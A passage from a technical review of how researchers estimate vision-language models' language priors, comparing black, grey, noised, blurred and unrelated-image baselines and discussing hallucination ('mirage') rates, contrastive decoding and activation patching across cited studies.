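| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Before training, the model already acknowledged the problem in about a quarter of its replies to black images. Its mirage rate was higher for black images than for wrong ones, partly because of the scoring. A model shown a wrong photograph can avoid a mirage by describing it, but a black image contains little to describe.

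Training nearly eliminated mirages on black images, but many remained on wrong images from the same domain. In all 15 trained versions of the ten models, mirages were rarest on black images and most common on wrong images from the same domain. Training also raised the share of correct images for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer, from 2.6% to 14.8%.

The remaining 24.4% is probably too high. In a check of 420 replies from five versions of the model, the overall mirage rate was 39.0% according to the judge and 24.6% according to human labels. The judge and the human annotators agreed well on black images, and most of the excess came from wrong images.

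The paper also offers an explanation of mirages. Ordinary training never includes an absent or mismatched image, so it doesn't determine how the model should respond to one. The researchers suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

$$p_\theta(y \mid \varnothing, x) = \int p_\theta(y \mid v, x)\,\hat p(v \mid x)\,dv \approx p_\theta(y \mid v^\star, x)$$

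Here $\hat p(v \mid x)$ is the probability of image $v$ given $x$ under the training data, and $v^\star$ is the most likely image. The first step assumes that the text-only answer equals the average over images, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The second step works only if one kind of image dominates, and none did in the equal mix of kitchens and beaches. The formula uses ∅ for an absent image, but the experiments use a black image, which the model can recognise and describe.

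### A prior that a black image hides

The researchers then repeated the second stage of training with different combinations of images. These results come from a separate set of 500 questions.

| Images used in training | Mirages on black images | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
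| Correct and black | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
| All four | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |

Adding black images to the correct ones eliminated mirages on black images but hardly changed the rates for wrong images. The model had learned to recognise a black frame, which doesn't require reading the question. Testing only with black images would show no answers based on the prior, even though the model still answered more than nine in ten questions about wrong images as if the images were suitable.

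Those rates don't measure the prior directly, since a model may either ignore a wrong X-ray or misread it. They also depend on the length of the replies. The correct answers used in training were very short, and a short answer leaves no room to mention a problem with the image. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Likewise, a one-word "no" to a question about a refrigerator doesn't show whether the model noticed that the image was blank.

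Newer models also differ in how often they express uncertainty when evidence is missing. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scientific figures with blurred labels. GPT-5.2 invented the unreadable content in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. Two models with equally strong priors could therefore give very different results with a blank image.

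Before its main study, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions with the images removed. At least one model answered correctly on 46.1% of the questions, but lucky guesses inflate that figure. Five models guessing at random would have produced at least one correct answer on 69.9% of the multiple-choice questions and 96.9% of the yes/no questions; the observed rates were 61.0% and 86.2%. The 17.5% rate on open-ended questions is more informative because those answers are harder to guess.

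The models declined to answer 43% of the questions about scanned documents and 49% of those about text in photographs, nearly all of which were open-ended. They declined only 3% of the questions in MedXpertQA and practically none in MicroVQA, which are both multiple-choice. Part of this difference comes from the subject matter, since a model can't guess the total on an invoice it hasn't seen, but a list of options probably also makes models more likely to answer.

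The averages are harder to interpret because they include GPT-5.5. It returned empty replies to 78.9% of questions without images and 38.4% of questions with images, perhaps partly because replies were limited to 128 tokens. The preliminary run also used mostly different models from the main study, so its results can't be used to compare removing an image with blackening it.

### "None of the above"

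*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka et al., 2025) tested how models behave when they can reject all the options. The test used 658 short videos in which the sound came from a visible object, such as a barking dog. The models had to choose the class that best described the visual content. In one condition, the researchers replaced every frame with black but kept the sound.

Without an option to reject, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the right class for 76.7% of the original videos and 45.3% of the blackened ones, so it kept 59% of its accuracy. The model must have inferred most of its correct answers on the blackened videos from the sound, as the researchers also conclude, because the wording of the question gives no clue about which video it belongs to. The usual rule would therefore be mostly wrong to attribute the retained accuracy to the language prior.

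They then added the answer option "None of the above", which was correct for black frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it 3.0% of the time, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 10.9% and Qwen3-Omni-30B 15.1%. A Gemini Pro model chose it 47.4% of the time; the paper labels this model 1.5 in one table and 2.5 in another, with the same figures in both. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on videos with matching and mismatched sound, it chose the option 90.3% of the time, although the training included neither black frames nor "None of the above".

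A model can get a high percentage here by recognising that the picture is missing or by tending to choose "None of the above" whatever it is shown. A model that always chose it would score 100%. Separating the two would require offering the option with the original videos too, but Chen, Chakka and colleagues report accuracy on those only without it. ChatBridge, an older model, chose the option for 55.8% of the blackened videos but was right about only 51.6% of the original ones, so it may have chosen the option without recognising that the picture was missing.

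Forced choice creates an apparent prior because the model always has to pick an option. After researchers rescale the probabilities of *k* options to sum to 1, at least one option has a probability of 1/*k* or more, even if the model has no real preference. Suppose a model picks the first of four options whenever it can't tell. If the options are in random order, its blank-image answer will match its real-image answer on about a quarter of the questions, and researchers who measure answer agreement will attribute those matches to the prior. They can detect the problem by changing the order of the options, because a model that relies on the prior should choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list. Repeating the run in the same order won't help, since the model will pick the first option again.

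For a yes/no question such as "Is there a refrigerator?", the experimenter can add "cannot tell" as a third option. With a black image, "no" is correct about the black image itself, while "cannot tell" is correct about the photograph it replaced. If the model chooses "cannot tell", the experimenter knows not to count a "no" it gives when limited to yes or no as evidence of a prior. If it still chooses "no", it may be describing the black image or relying on an expectation that there is no refrigerator.

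## Noised and blurred images

Noise covers a picture with random variation, and blur smooths away its fine detail. Unlike with a blank image, the experimenter can choose how much of the picture to remove. The model still receives the usual number of visual tokens. But weak noise may leave the object visible, and strong noise produces a texture that photographs rarely contain.

In the table, *v* is the original image, *v*′ is the altered one and *h* is a visual token. *ε* is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawn separately for each value.

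| Type | Formula | What remains of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | $v' = \epsilon$ | Nothing |
| Mixed noise | $v' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,v + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$ | A weakened copy, whose strength depends on $\bar\alpha$ |
| Matched noise | $v'_c = \mu_c + \sigma_c\,\epsilon$ | The average and spread of each colour channel *c* |
| Noise on visual tokens | $h' = h + k\,\sigma_h\,\epsilon$ | The original token, with noise on top |
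| Gaussian blur | $v'(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} G_\sigma(i,j)\,v(x-i,\,y-j)$ | Colours, layout and large shapes |

Replacing the normalised pixel values with pure noise produces a mean-filled image covered in speckles, because the noise varies around the average colour that preprocessing subtracts. With CLIP's settings, about 6% of the red values fall outside the range from black to white (−1.79 to 1.93), which cannot happen in a photograph.

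The matched noise in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* follows a normal distribution in each colour channel. Because the noise is matched to each image, a bright beach and a dark kitchen still give different noise, and the colour could hint at the scene. The noise also looks obviously different from a photograph because its three channels vary independently, whereas those in photographs mostly rise and fall together. A grey kitchen therefore becomes a field of coloured speckles.

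The paper used this noise to test whether pictures influence how the early layers of a VLM process text in languages other than English. Replacing the photographs with noise hardly changed its measures in LLaVA-1.5 or in six newer models. A small difference like this is easier to interpret than a large one, which could come from the loss of the picture or from the strangeness of the noise.

### Mixing noise into the picture

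Leng and colleagues took their procedure from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Each step weakens the picture slightly and adds a little noise:

$$v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon_t$$

Because the noise in each step is independent, *T* steps are equivalent to a single one:

$$v_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;v_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha = (1-\gamma)^T$$

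If the amount of noise varies from step to step, $\bar\alpha$ is the product of the factors for the individual steps, as *Contrastive Learning Guided Latent Diffusion Model for Image-to-Image Translation* (2025) explains. The method is still in use; *CONCOR* (November 2026), a benchmark of contrastive decoding, includes it.

Suppose a white refrigerator stands in front of a black wall. After CLIP's normalisation, their red values are 1.93 and −1.79, a gap of 3.72. With *γ* = 0.1, ten noising steps multiply the pixel values by 0.9⁵ = 0.59, which reduces the gap to 2.20, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.81. The gap at a single pixel is therefore 2.7 times the noise's standard deviation.

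A patch in LLaVA-1.5 has 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging over them divides the noise by 14 but leaves the gap unchanged.

| Steps | Weight of picture | Weight of noise | Gap ÷ noise, single pixel | Gap ÷ noise, patch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 2.7 | 38 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

After 30 steps, the noise at any one pixel is stronger than the difference between the refrigerator and the wall, but patch averages still separate the two clearly. The encoder's first layer computes weighted sums over each patch, so it could in principle recover this contrast. Large shapes therefore remain detectable under noise that hides small ones. CLIP may still not recognise the large shapes, since it learned mostly from clean pictures.

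### What the model can still see

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how many uncut fruits were in a picture. It answered 4 for the original image, and 3, 2 and 0 after 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise. They conclude that the noise hid some of the fruit and that the model answered from what it could still see.

The paper calls "four" a hallucination in one place and correct in another, so the example doesn't show whether noise made the answer worse. The downward trend is still informative, because if the model had relied on a language prior, its answer should have settled at some typical number of fruits. Zero would be a strange answer to expect from a prior about uncut fruit, but it is the correct count for a picture of pure noise. But this is only one picture, and random variation in the noise could have produced part of the trend.

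Suppose a model is asked whether an image contains a refrigerator. Under light noise, it may keep answering "yes" because the refrigerator is still visible, and the usual comparison would attribute that answer to the prior. Under heavy noise, it may answer "no" because only speckles are visible, and the comparison would then understate the prior.

The step counts in the fruit example don't fit the constant *γ* of 0.1 that Leng and colleagues give. At that rate, 100 steps would leave 0.5% of the picture's contrast, and the model would have been unlikely to find three fruits. The software probably adds less noise in the early steps. *Pensieve* (2024) describes such a schedule, in which the picture is almost indistinguishable from pure noise at step 999. Leng and colleagues used 999 steps for POPE and 500 for two other benchmarks, but how much of the picture is left also depends on the schedule,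 and is measured by the picture's weight, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$.

Yin and colleagues also report LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy and share of "yes" answers on noised versions of POPE's images. Half of POPE's questions ask about objects that are in the original image and half about objects that are not, so those two figures determine how often the model answered "yes" to each kind.

| Questions | "Yes" with real images | "Yes" with noised images |
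|---|---|---|
| COCO, random version: present objects | 76.3% | 54.9% |
| COCO, random version: absent objects | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| GQA, adversarial version: present objects | 84.9% | 62.8% |
| GQA, adversarial version: absent objects | 23.1% | 19.8% |

Noise made the model miss many more objects but hallucinate slightly fewer. This conflicts with the assumption behind contrastive decoding with noised images, which is that noise encourages hallucinations and that subtracting the model's predictions for the noised image removes them.

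The noised images must also have contained usable evidence. On GQA, the model answered "yes" for 62.8% of the present objects and only 19.8% of the absent ones. Without visual evidence, it could have distinguished them only by how plausible each object sounded, and the adversarial version uses absent objects that sound plausible. Many of the "yes" answers that remained after noise was added were therefore probably based on the images.

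### Frequent objects and objects that belong together

In 2023, Leng and colleagues presented evidence that noise increases hallucinations. With distorted COCO pictures, the objects that models hallucinated most often tended to be the most common ones in COCO. Models also hallucinated three objects that often appear with dining tables more frequently. In another example, a picture showed a black banana among colourful fruit. As the noise increased, "black" became less probable and the model came to favour ordinary banana colours such as yellow and green.

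The researchers concluded that visual uncertainty amplifies both language priors and the statistical biases of the training data. But if the log-odds of an answer are the sum of a prior and the evidence from the picture, weakening the evidence moves the answer towards the prior even if the prior stays the same. This is a reasonable explanation for the banana result, and it would make the noised run a useful indication of which colours the model expects.

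The frequency finding is harder to interpret because blurred perception could also produce it. An encoder trained on many images of people and chairs may encode an unclear upright shape as something like a person or a chair. That bias would be learned from images and might not appear in a text-only run.

The dining-table finding suggests that the noise left part of the scene visible. Unless the question mentions the table, a model can favour objects that go with tables only if it has detected some sign of one. The association is then an image prior. If the model was writing a caption, its own words "dining table" may have made "chair" more likely, but something must first have led it to write those words.

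An experimenter could separate these explanations by repeating the questions without the picture and with noised pictures of rooms that contain no table. If the model reports chairs equally often in all three conditions, the wording of the questions is probably enough to produce that answer. If it reports them mainly in noised pictures of dining rooms, it is probably still recognising the room.

### Heavy noise as a strange input

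Even when noise completely hides the picture, the model can still respond to the noise itself. Fine speckles might resemble television static, gravel or carpet, or suggest a damaged file. None of the studies here isolates the effect of texture, but several suggest that noise can disturb a model's internal processing.

Some experimenters add noise directly to the visual tokens. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used noise with three times the spread of the tokens. All five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-14B, fell to about 50% accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions. The researchers took this to confirm that the noise had destroyed the visual information.

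But the noised tokens probably still contained the information. If a token's values have an average near zero, adding noise three times as strong leaves a cosine similarity of about 1/√10 = 0.32 with the original. Two unrelated random vectors with 4,000 components would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The original signal is therefore easy to detect mathematically, and the low accuracy shows only that the models could no longer use it. The accuracy doesn't show what they answered instead, because always saying "yes" or always saying "no" also gives 50%.

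The study used this noise for *activation patching*, a method of finding which parts of a model carry the information needed for an answer. Researchers run the model on an intact input and a corrupted one, then copy one component's output from the intact run into the corrupted run. If the correct answer returns, that component probably carried the necessary information.

### Word replacement and picture replacement

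In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with word replacement in text-only models. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" by either adding strong noise to its vector or replacing it with "Mary". The replacement makes "John" the right answer.

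Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between words, normally copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. In 500 intact sentences, an average of 0.58 of their attention went to "Mary". After word replacement, the pattern was the same with the names switched. With noise, 0.26 went to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

Zhang and Nanda interpret the split as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. But a model that works properly might also divide its attention if the input doesn't show clearly which name occurred twice. Word replacement avoids that ambiguity because the new sentence is as clear as the original.

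Their next test is better evidence of disruption. They restored the output of the heads that keep the copying heads from copying the wrong name. This brought the model's preference for the correct name back to 1.04 after word replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. After noise, the model still couldn't make full use of the restored information. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are wrong in general.

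In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to pictures by replacing noise with pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP a question with two possible answers. Patching with the image pairs indicated that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers were important, whereas patching with noise highlighted only the last layer.

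The researchers consider the image pairs more reliable, partly because earlier studies of language models had also found the middle layers important. That is weak support, since nobody knows independently which layers a VLM should use for these questions. They got very similar results in BLIP when they made the pairs by editing one picture with an image generator, so the result doesn't depend on photographs from one dataset. But this doesn't show that noise gives the wrong answer. Noise and image pairs may measure different things, because a picture of a goat, unlike noise, supplies evidence for another answer.

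### What applies to whole-image baselines

Noised images are strange input that can change how a model processes everything after them. If the noise disrupts the mechanism that normally turns the word "refrigerator" into an answer, comparing a run on the original image with a run on the noised one will count that disruption as part of the image's contribution.

The size of the effect in GPT-2 is weak evidence about VLMs. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the vector of a single word. Noise in an image first passes through an encoder, which may turn it into fairly ordinary visual tokens or very unusual ones. Adding noise after the encoder is closer to their experiment, but it affects hundreds of tokens at once.

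Replacing the picture with a matched one avoids the strange input but changes what the experiment measures. For the refrigerator question, the matched picture would be the same kitchen with the refrigerator removed. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses an image-editing model to alter pictures, which is one way to make such a pair. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", the refrigerator affected the answer. If it stays "yes", the model may have relied on expectation or misread the picture. Neither result shows what the model would answer with no visual evidence.

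Despite these problems, noise can help locate the parts of a model that contribute to hallucinations. Liu and colleagues used it to identify components that were more influential when a model hallucinated, then weakened those components while giving the models clean images. Hallucinations on POPE's adversarial questions fell by 40–76%, and accuracy dropped by at most two percentage points. Weakening randomly chosen components did not reduce hallucinations systematically. But these results don't make a model's answers under noise a good measure of its language prior.

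### Curves over noise and blur

Testing several levels of noise or blur can show the level at which an answer changes, which testing a single level can't. Leng and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's results on POPE fell as the number of noise steps increased. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, testing only the 500-step picture would have produced an answer of zero and missed the gradual loss of the fruit.

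Blur works differently from noise because it removes fine patterns before coarse ones. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, whose width depends on *σ*. A pattern that repeats every *λ* pixels keeps the following fraction of its contrast:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

A blur with *σ* = 2 reduces a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, roughly the scale of small print, to 29% of its original contrast. A pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 99% of its contrast at *σ* = 2 and 13% at *σ* = 32. A blurred refrigerator may therefore remain visible as a pale block in a recognisable kitchen, and the model's answer may still be "yes" based on the image.

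Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured how blurring a picture changed four recent models' preferences when the picture and a text passage supported different answers. For example, a photograph might show a blue sky while the passage described it as grey. They blurred the pictures at six levels, from *σ* = 0 to 32. For scanned documents, a blur of *σ* = 2 was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the picture's answer to the passage's. For photographs, the preference shifted gradually.

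The same blur removes different amounts of evidence from different pictures. An experimenter who uses *σ* = 2 for a mixed benchmark might conclude that models depend heavily on pictures of documents and hardly at all on photographs, even though the blur left most of the photographs' content in place. These curves don't measure a language prior directly, because the passage also provided evidence.

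The study's model of the results is also relevant to two-run comparisons. It defines the picture's evidence as the log-odds of an answer with the picture minus the log-odds without picture or passage, and does the same for the passage. With $e_V$ and $e_T$ for these two amounts and $\pi_0$ for the log-odds without either, it predicts the log-odds with both as

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

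where the *β*s are fitted weights. The researchers fitted the weights on examples in which they had degraded at most one source, then predicted the results for new examples with both degraded. The formula accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. This supports treating a picture's contribution as a difference in log-odds, at least when the model has to choose between two answers.

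If blur only removes evidence, the model's answer should approach that of the text-only run as the blur gets stronger. The same test works for noise. If the results level off at the text-only value, they support both baselines. If they level off elsewhere, at least one baseline is affecting the answer in some way besides removing evidence.

In the invented kitchen example, the probability of "yes" was 0.90 with the real image, 0.75 with a noised one and 0.60 without an image. Suppose the noised image had ten steps of noise at *γ* = 0.1, and the experimenter also tests three more noise levels.

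| Steps (invented results) | P(yes) | Log-odds of yes | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 0.38 | −0.49 | −0.22 |

The measured prior share ranges from 0.50 to −0.22, depending on the noise level. At 30 steps it is close to the text-only share of 0.18, but it keeps falling below that value as more noise is added, probably because the model increasingly treats the noise as a picture without a refrigerator. The curve is nearly flat at the end, which suggests that little of the kitchen remains visible, but this doesn't make 0.38 the model's prior.

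### Why one draw isn't enough

Unlike a black image, random noise differs with every draw. Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random version with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, and its accuracy was identical in every run. When they subtracted the scores for a noised image, accuracy varied between runs, most likely because of the noise. The standard deviation was 0.28 percentage points, or about eight of the 3,000 questions.

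This figure may understate how many answers changed, because a new error on one question can cancel a correction on another. If a model answers "yes" to the refrigerator question under 70% of possible noise draws, a single draw has a 30% chance of giving "no". Even with 20 draws, the estimated rate of "yes" answers would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Averages over a whole benchmark need fewer noise draws per picture. When Lin and colleagues used noise images to correct caption scores, three images worked almost as well as 1,000. To reduce random variation in a curve across noise levels, the experimenter can use the same noise pattern at every level and change only its weight. The experimenter then repeats the curve with other patterns and reports how much the results vary. More draws make the average more precise, but they don't remove the effects of features that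 all noise images share, such as looking like static.

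## How much the result depends on the baseline chosen

Several studies have run multiple baselines on the same model with the same questions, which shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Most of these studies measured something other than object claims.

In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of baselines, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked about the colour, shape, number, actions and relations of COCO's 80 kinds of object. They gave the model no image, a meaningless placeholder token, pure noise, or a picture that they describe as entirely black or white. The model still gave specific answers, often "white" for colour, "round" for shape and "many" for number. The questions assume that the object is in the picture, so they don't test whether the model would claim it is there. When the picture is white, the answer "white"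 may also simply describe the picture.

The pictures described as black and white may have been other colours, because the paper also describes them as arrays of zeros and ones. An array of ones is a light brownish grey in CLIP's normalised input, about (191, 183, 174) on the 0–255 scale, and practically black in an ordinary image file.

Zhang and colleagues also used each baseline to correct the model's answers. They divided the probability of each answer with the real image by its probability in the baseline run and chose the answer with the highest result. With only two answers, "yes" wins if

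$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}(\text{yes})}{p_{\text{base}}(\text{yes})} > \frac{1 - p_{\text{real}}(\text{yes})}{1 - p_{\text{base}}(\text{yes})}$$

which is true exactly when $p_{\text{real}}(\text{yes}) > p_{\text{base}}(\text{yes})$. The baseline probability therefore becomes the threshold for answering "yes". In the invented kitchen example, the threshold is 0.60 for the text-only run and 0.30 for the black image. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.50 for some other kitchen, the corrected answer would be "yes" with the black baseline and "no" with the text-only one.

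Correcting with noise, black or white images did not consistently improve results, and the effect varied with question type, so the researchers preferred to remove the image or use placeholders. Their tests included POPE, which measures object claims, but a better score shows only that the threshold was useful. If a model answers "yes" too often, almost any baseline that gives "yes" a high probability will raise the score, whether or not it matches the model's prior.

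The same caution applies when researchers use a baseline for training. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a VLM's internal vectors whether its answer would be correct. When the answer was correct, training penalised the network unless its confidence with the photograph exceeded its confidence with a black image of the same size by a set margin. The tests covered five VLMs and included 9,000 POPE questions. The researchers use the contrast with the black image to predict correctness and say that they don't measure visual grounding directly. A baseline can provide a useful contrast for this purpose even if it doesn't estimate the language prior accurately.

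### Default answers

*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* compares baselines in more detail, though for driving decisions rather than object claims. SmolVLM's action changed far more often without an image than with a grey one. The researchers also tested larger models on 144 frames from a driving simulator, where each model chose from STOP, SLOW, STRAIGHT, LEFT and RIGHT. The table shows how often four of them chose the same action with each baseline as with the real frame.

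| Model | Grey image | Noise | No image | Frame from another traffic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.333 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 0.222 | 0.090 | 0.222 | 0.479 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.986 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.229 | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.208 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B gives identical results for the first three baselines because it chose STOP in all 432 runs. It also chose STOP on 57 of the 144 real frames, so agreement is 0.396. If its default had been SLOW, which it chose on 37 real frames, agreement would have been 0.257. Agreement therefore depends on how often the model's default happens to match its answers on the real frames.

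Those 57 matching answers should not be attributed to a prior, because the model probably stopped in response to a vehicle it saw close ahead. The median gap to the vehicle ahead was 5 metres on the real frames where the model stopped and 26.8 metres on those where it slowed down. This is another case of overdetermination, and using three baselines instead of one did not reveal it.

Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner's default answer was SLOW for the grey image and STOP for noise. It chose SLOW on 32 of the real frames and STOP on 13, which accounts exactly for its agreement of 0.222 with the grey baseline and 0.090 with the noise baseline. The apparent prior share falls by more than half when noise replaces grey, but only because the model rarely chose STOP on real frames.

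MiniCPM-V-4.5 is the clearest case of baselines agreeing on a misleading result. It output STOP when given a grey image, noise or no image, and SLOW for 142 of the 144 real frames. An experimenter who tried all three baselines would find that the baseline action never matched the action for the real frame, and would conclude that the image determined every action. But when the researchers swapped in a frame from another traffic scenario, the action stayed the same 98.6% of the time. The model's action depended on whether the image showed a road and hardly at all on what was on the road.

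Suppose a model is asked whether a kitchen contains a refrigerator, and it answers "yes" for every photograph of a kitchen and "no" for black, grey and noised images. Under all three baselines, the "yes" would count as based on the photograph, even though it doesn't depend on whether a refrigerator is visible. Photographs of other kitchens without refrigerators would reveal this, because the model would still answer "yes".

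The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the baseline. In a separate test with the grey image, SmolVLM's agreement was 0.89 with the standard prompt, 0.47 with a minimal one and 1.00 when the prompt included worked examples. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's agreement fell from 0.37 with the standard prompt to zero with examples. A comparison of baselines made with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

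### Repeating the same run

Kimi-K3 appears to depend heavily on the picture, because its action with the grey image differed from its action with the real frame 77.1% of the time. But the researchers also sent each real frame twice, and the two answers differed 79.2% of the time. They call this rate of self-disagreement the *noise floor* and subtract it:

$$D_{\text{adj}} = \big(1 - \text{agree}(\text{real}, \text{grey})\big) - \big(1 - \text{agree}(\text{real}, \text{repeat})\big)$$

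For Kimi-K3, the difference is 0.771 − 0.792 = −0.021. On the repeated run, the model matched its earlier answer on about 21% of frames, close to the 20% expected if it chose at random among five actions. Without the repeated run, nearly all the disagreement would have counted as an effect of the picture.

The results varied even at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable token. The models ran on remote servers, and their noise floors were 0.000 for MiniCPM-V-4.5, 0.021 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.125 for Cosmos3. With a lower output limit, 60% of Kimi-K3's replies broke off before an answer. With a higher limit and a fixed output format, it answered almost at random, though the researchers don't claim that the model is inherently random.

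Subtracting the noise floor can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model is asked whether there is a refrigerator, and it answers "yes" in 60% of runs with a photograph and in every run with a black image. Two runs with the photograph disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while a run with the photograph and one with the black image disagree with probability 0.40. The adjusted value is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, even though the black image raised the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 1.

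A value near zero therefore doesn't prove that the picture had no influence. Kimi-K3's overall mix of actions differed between the real and grey frames (*p* < 0.0001), and the adjusted value was 0.160 when the researchers ran the same test half an hour earlier. They classify the model as random with respect to the picture. Its single answers were too unstable to compare, but the picture may still have made some actions more likely. Running each condition many times and comparing how often the model gives each answer would measure such a shift directly.

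The same paper separates changed decisions from missing ones, because refusals would otherwise count as disagreement. One model gave no usable answer on 54 of 144 grey frames, compared with 1 of 144 real frames. The researchers measured the association between picture and output with Cramér's *V*, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.46 when they counted unusable replies as an outcome and zero when they compared only the actions. The grey image affected whether the model gave a usable answer, but not which actions it chose when it did.

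### Models that reverse the order

The baseline that preserves the most accuracy differs from model to model. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven models use words such as "mine" and "yours". A picture shows a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table of objects. The model plays one of them and chooses between four sentences, such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours", so random guessing is right a quarter of the time. The results table shows accuracy without the correct picture.

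| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.633 | 0.266 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.657 | 0.633 | 0.391 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.484 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.211 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.070 |
| Ovis2-8B | 0.484 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ovis2-4B | 0.023 | 0.070 | 0.312 |

Dong and colleagues say that accuracy fell especially far with the unrelated image, which is true of GPT-4o and Gemma-3, but Llama-4-Scout and Ovis2-4B did best with it. Some smaller differences may be due to chance. Almost all the figures are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 trials per condition and a standard error of about four percentage points. GPT-4o's results with no image and with an empty one are therefore too close to separate with confidence, but its drop to 0.266 is far too large to be due to chance.

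Ovis2-8B answered nearly half the questions correctly without an image but none with an empty or unrelated one. A model that guessed at random would practically never get all 128 wrong, so Ovis2-8B must have either chosen wrong sentences systematically or given replies that didn't count as answers. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. A researcher who used only the empty image would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task without the picture.

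The prompt in this task states who is speaking, who is looking at the object and who owns it, so a careful reader can work out the right sentence without the picture. If the boy is speaking, the girl is looking and the object is the boy's, the right sentence is "You prefer mine". GPT-4o's score of 0.703 probably reflects its ability to follow these statements. An unrelated photograph contradicts them, which may be why it harmed performance so much more than an empty image. The task doesn't measure object claims, and its accuracy figures are weak evidence of the models' priors about what an image will show.

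### Black images against noise

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, come closer to measuring object claims. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions, 350 from POPE and the rest about counting, spatial relations and everyday knowledge. They asked each question separately with the real picture, a black image, noise around mid-grey, and an unrelated photograph without the objects named in the question. A language model judged whether each reply to the black or noise image invented an answer or acknowledged the problem with the image.

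| Model | Invented answers, black image | Invented answers, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Whether black or noise images produce more invented answers depends on the model. Replacing black with noise lowers Pixtral-12B's rate of invented answers by 39 percentage points and raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 22. The two Qwen3-VL models nearly always acknowledge the problem with the image in both cases.

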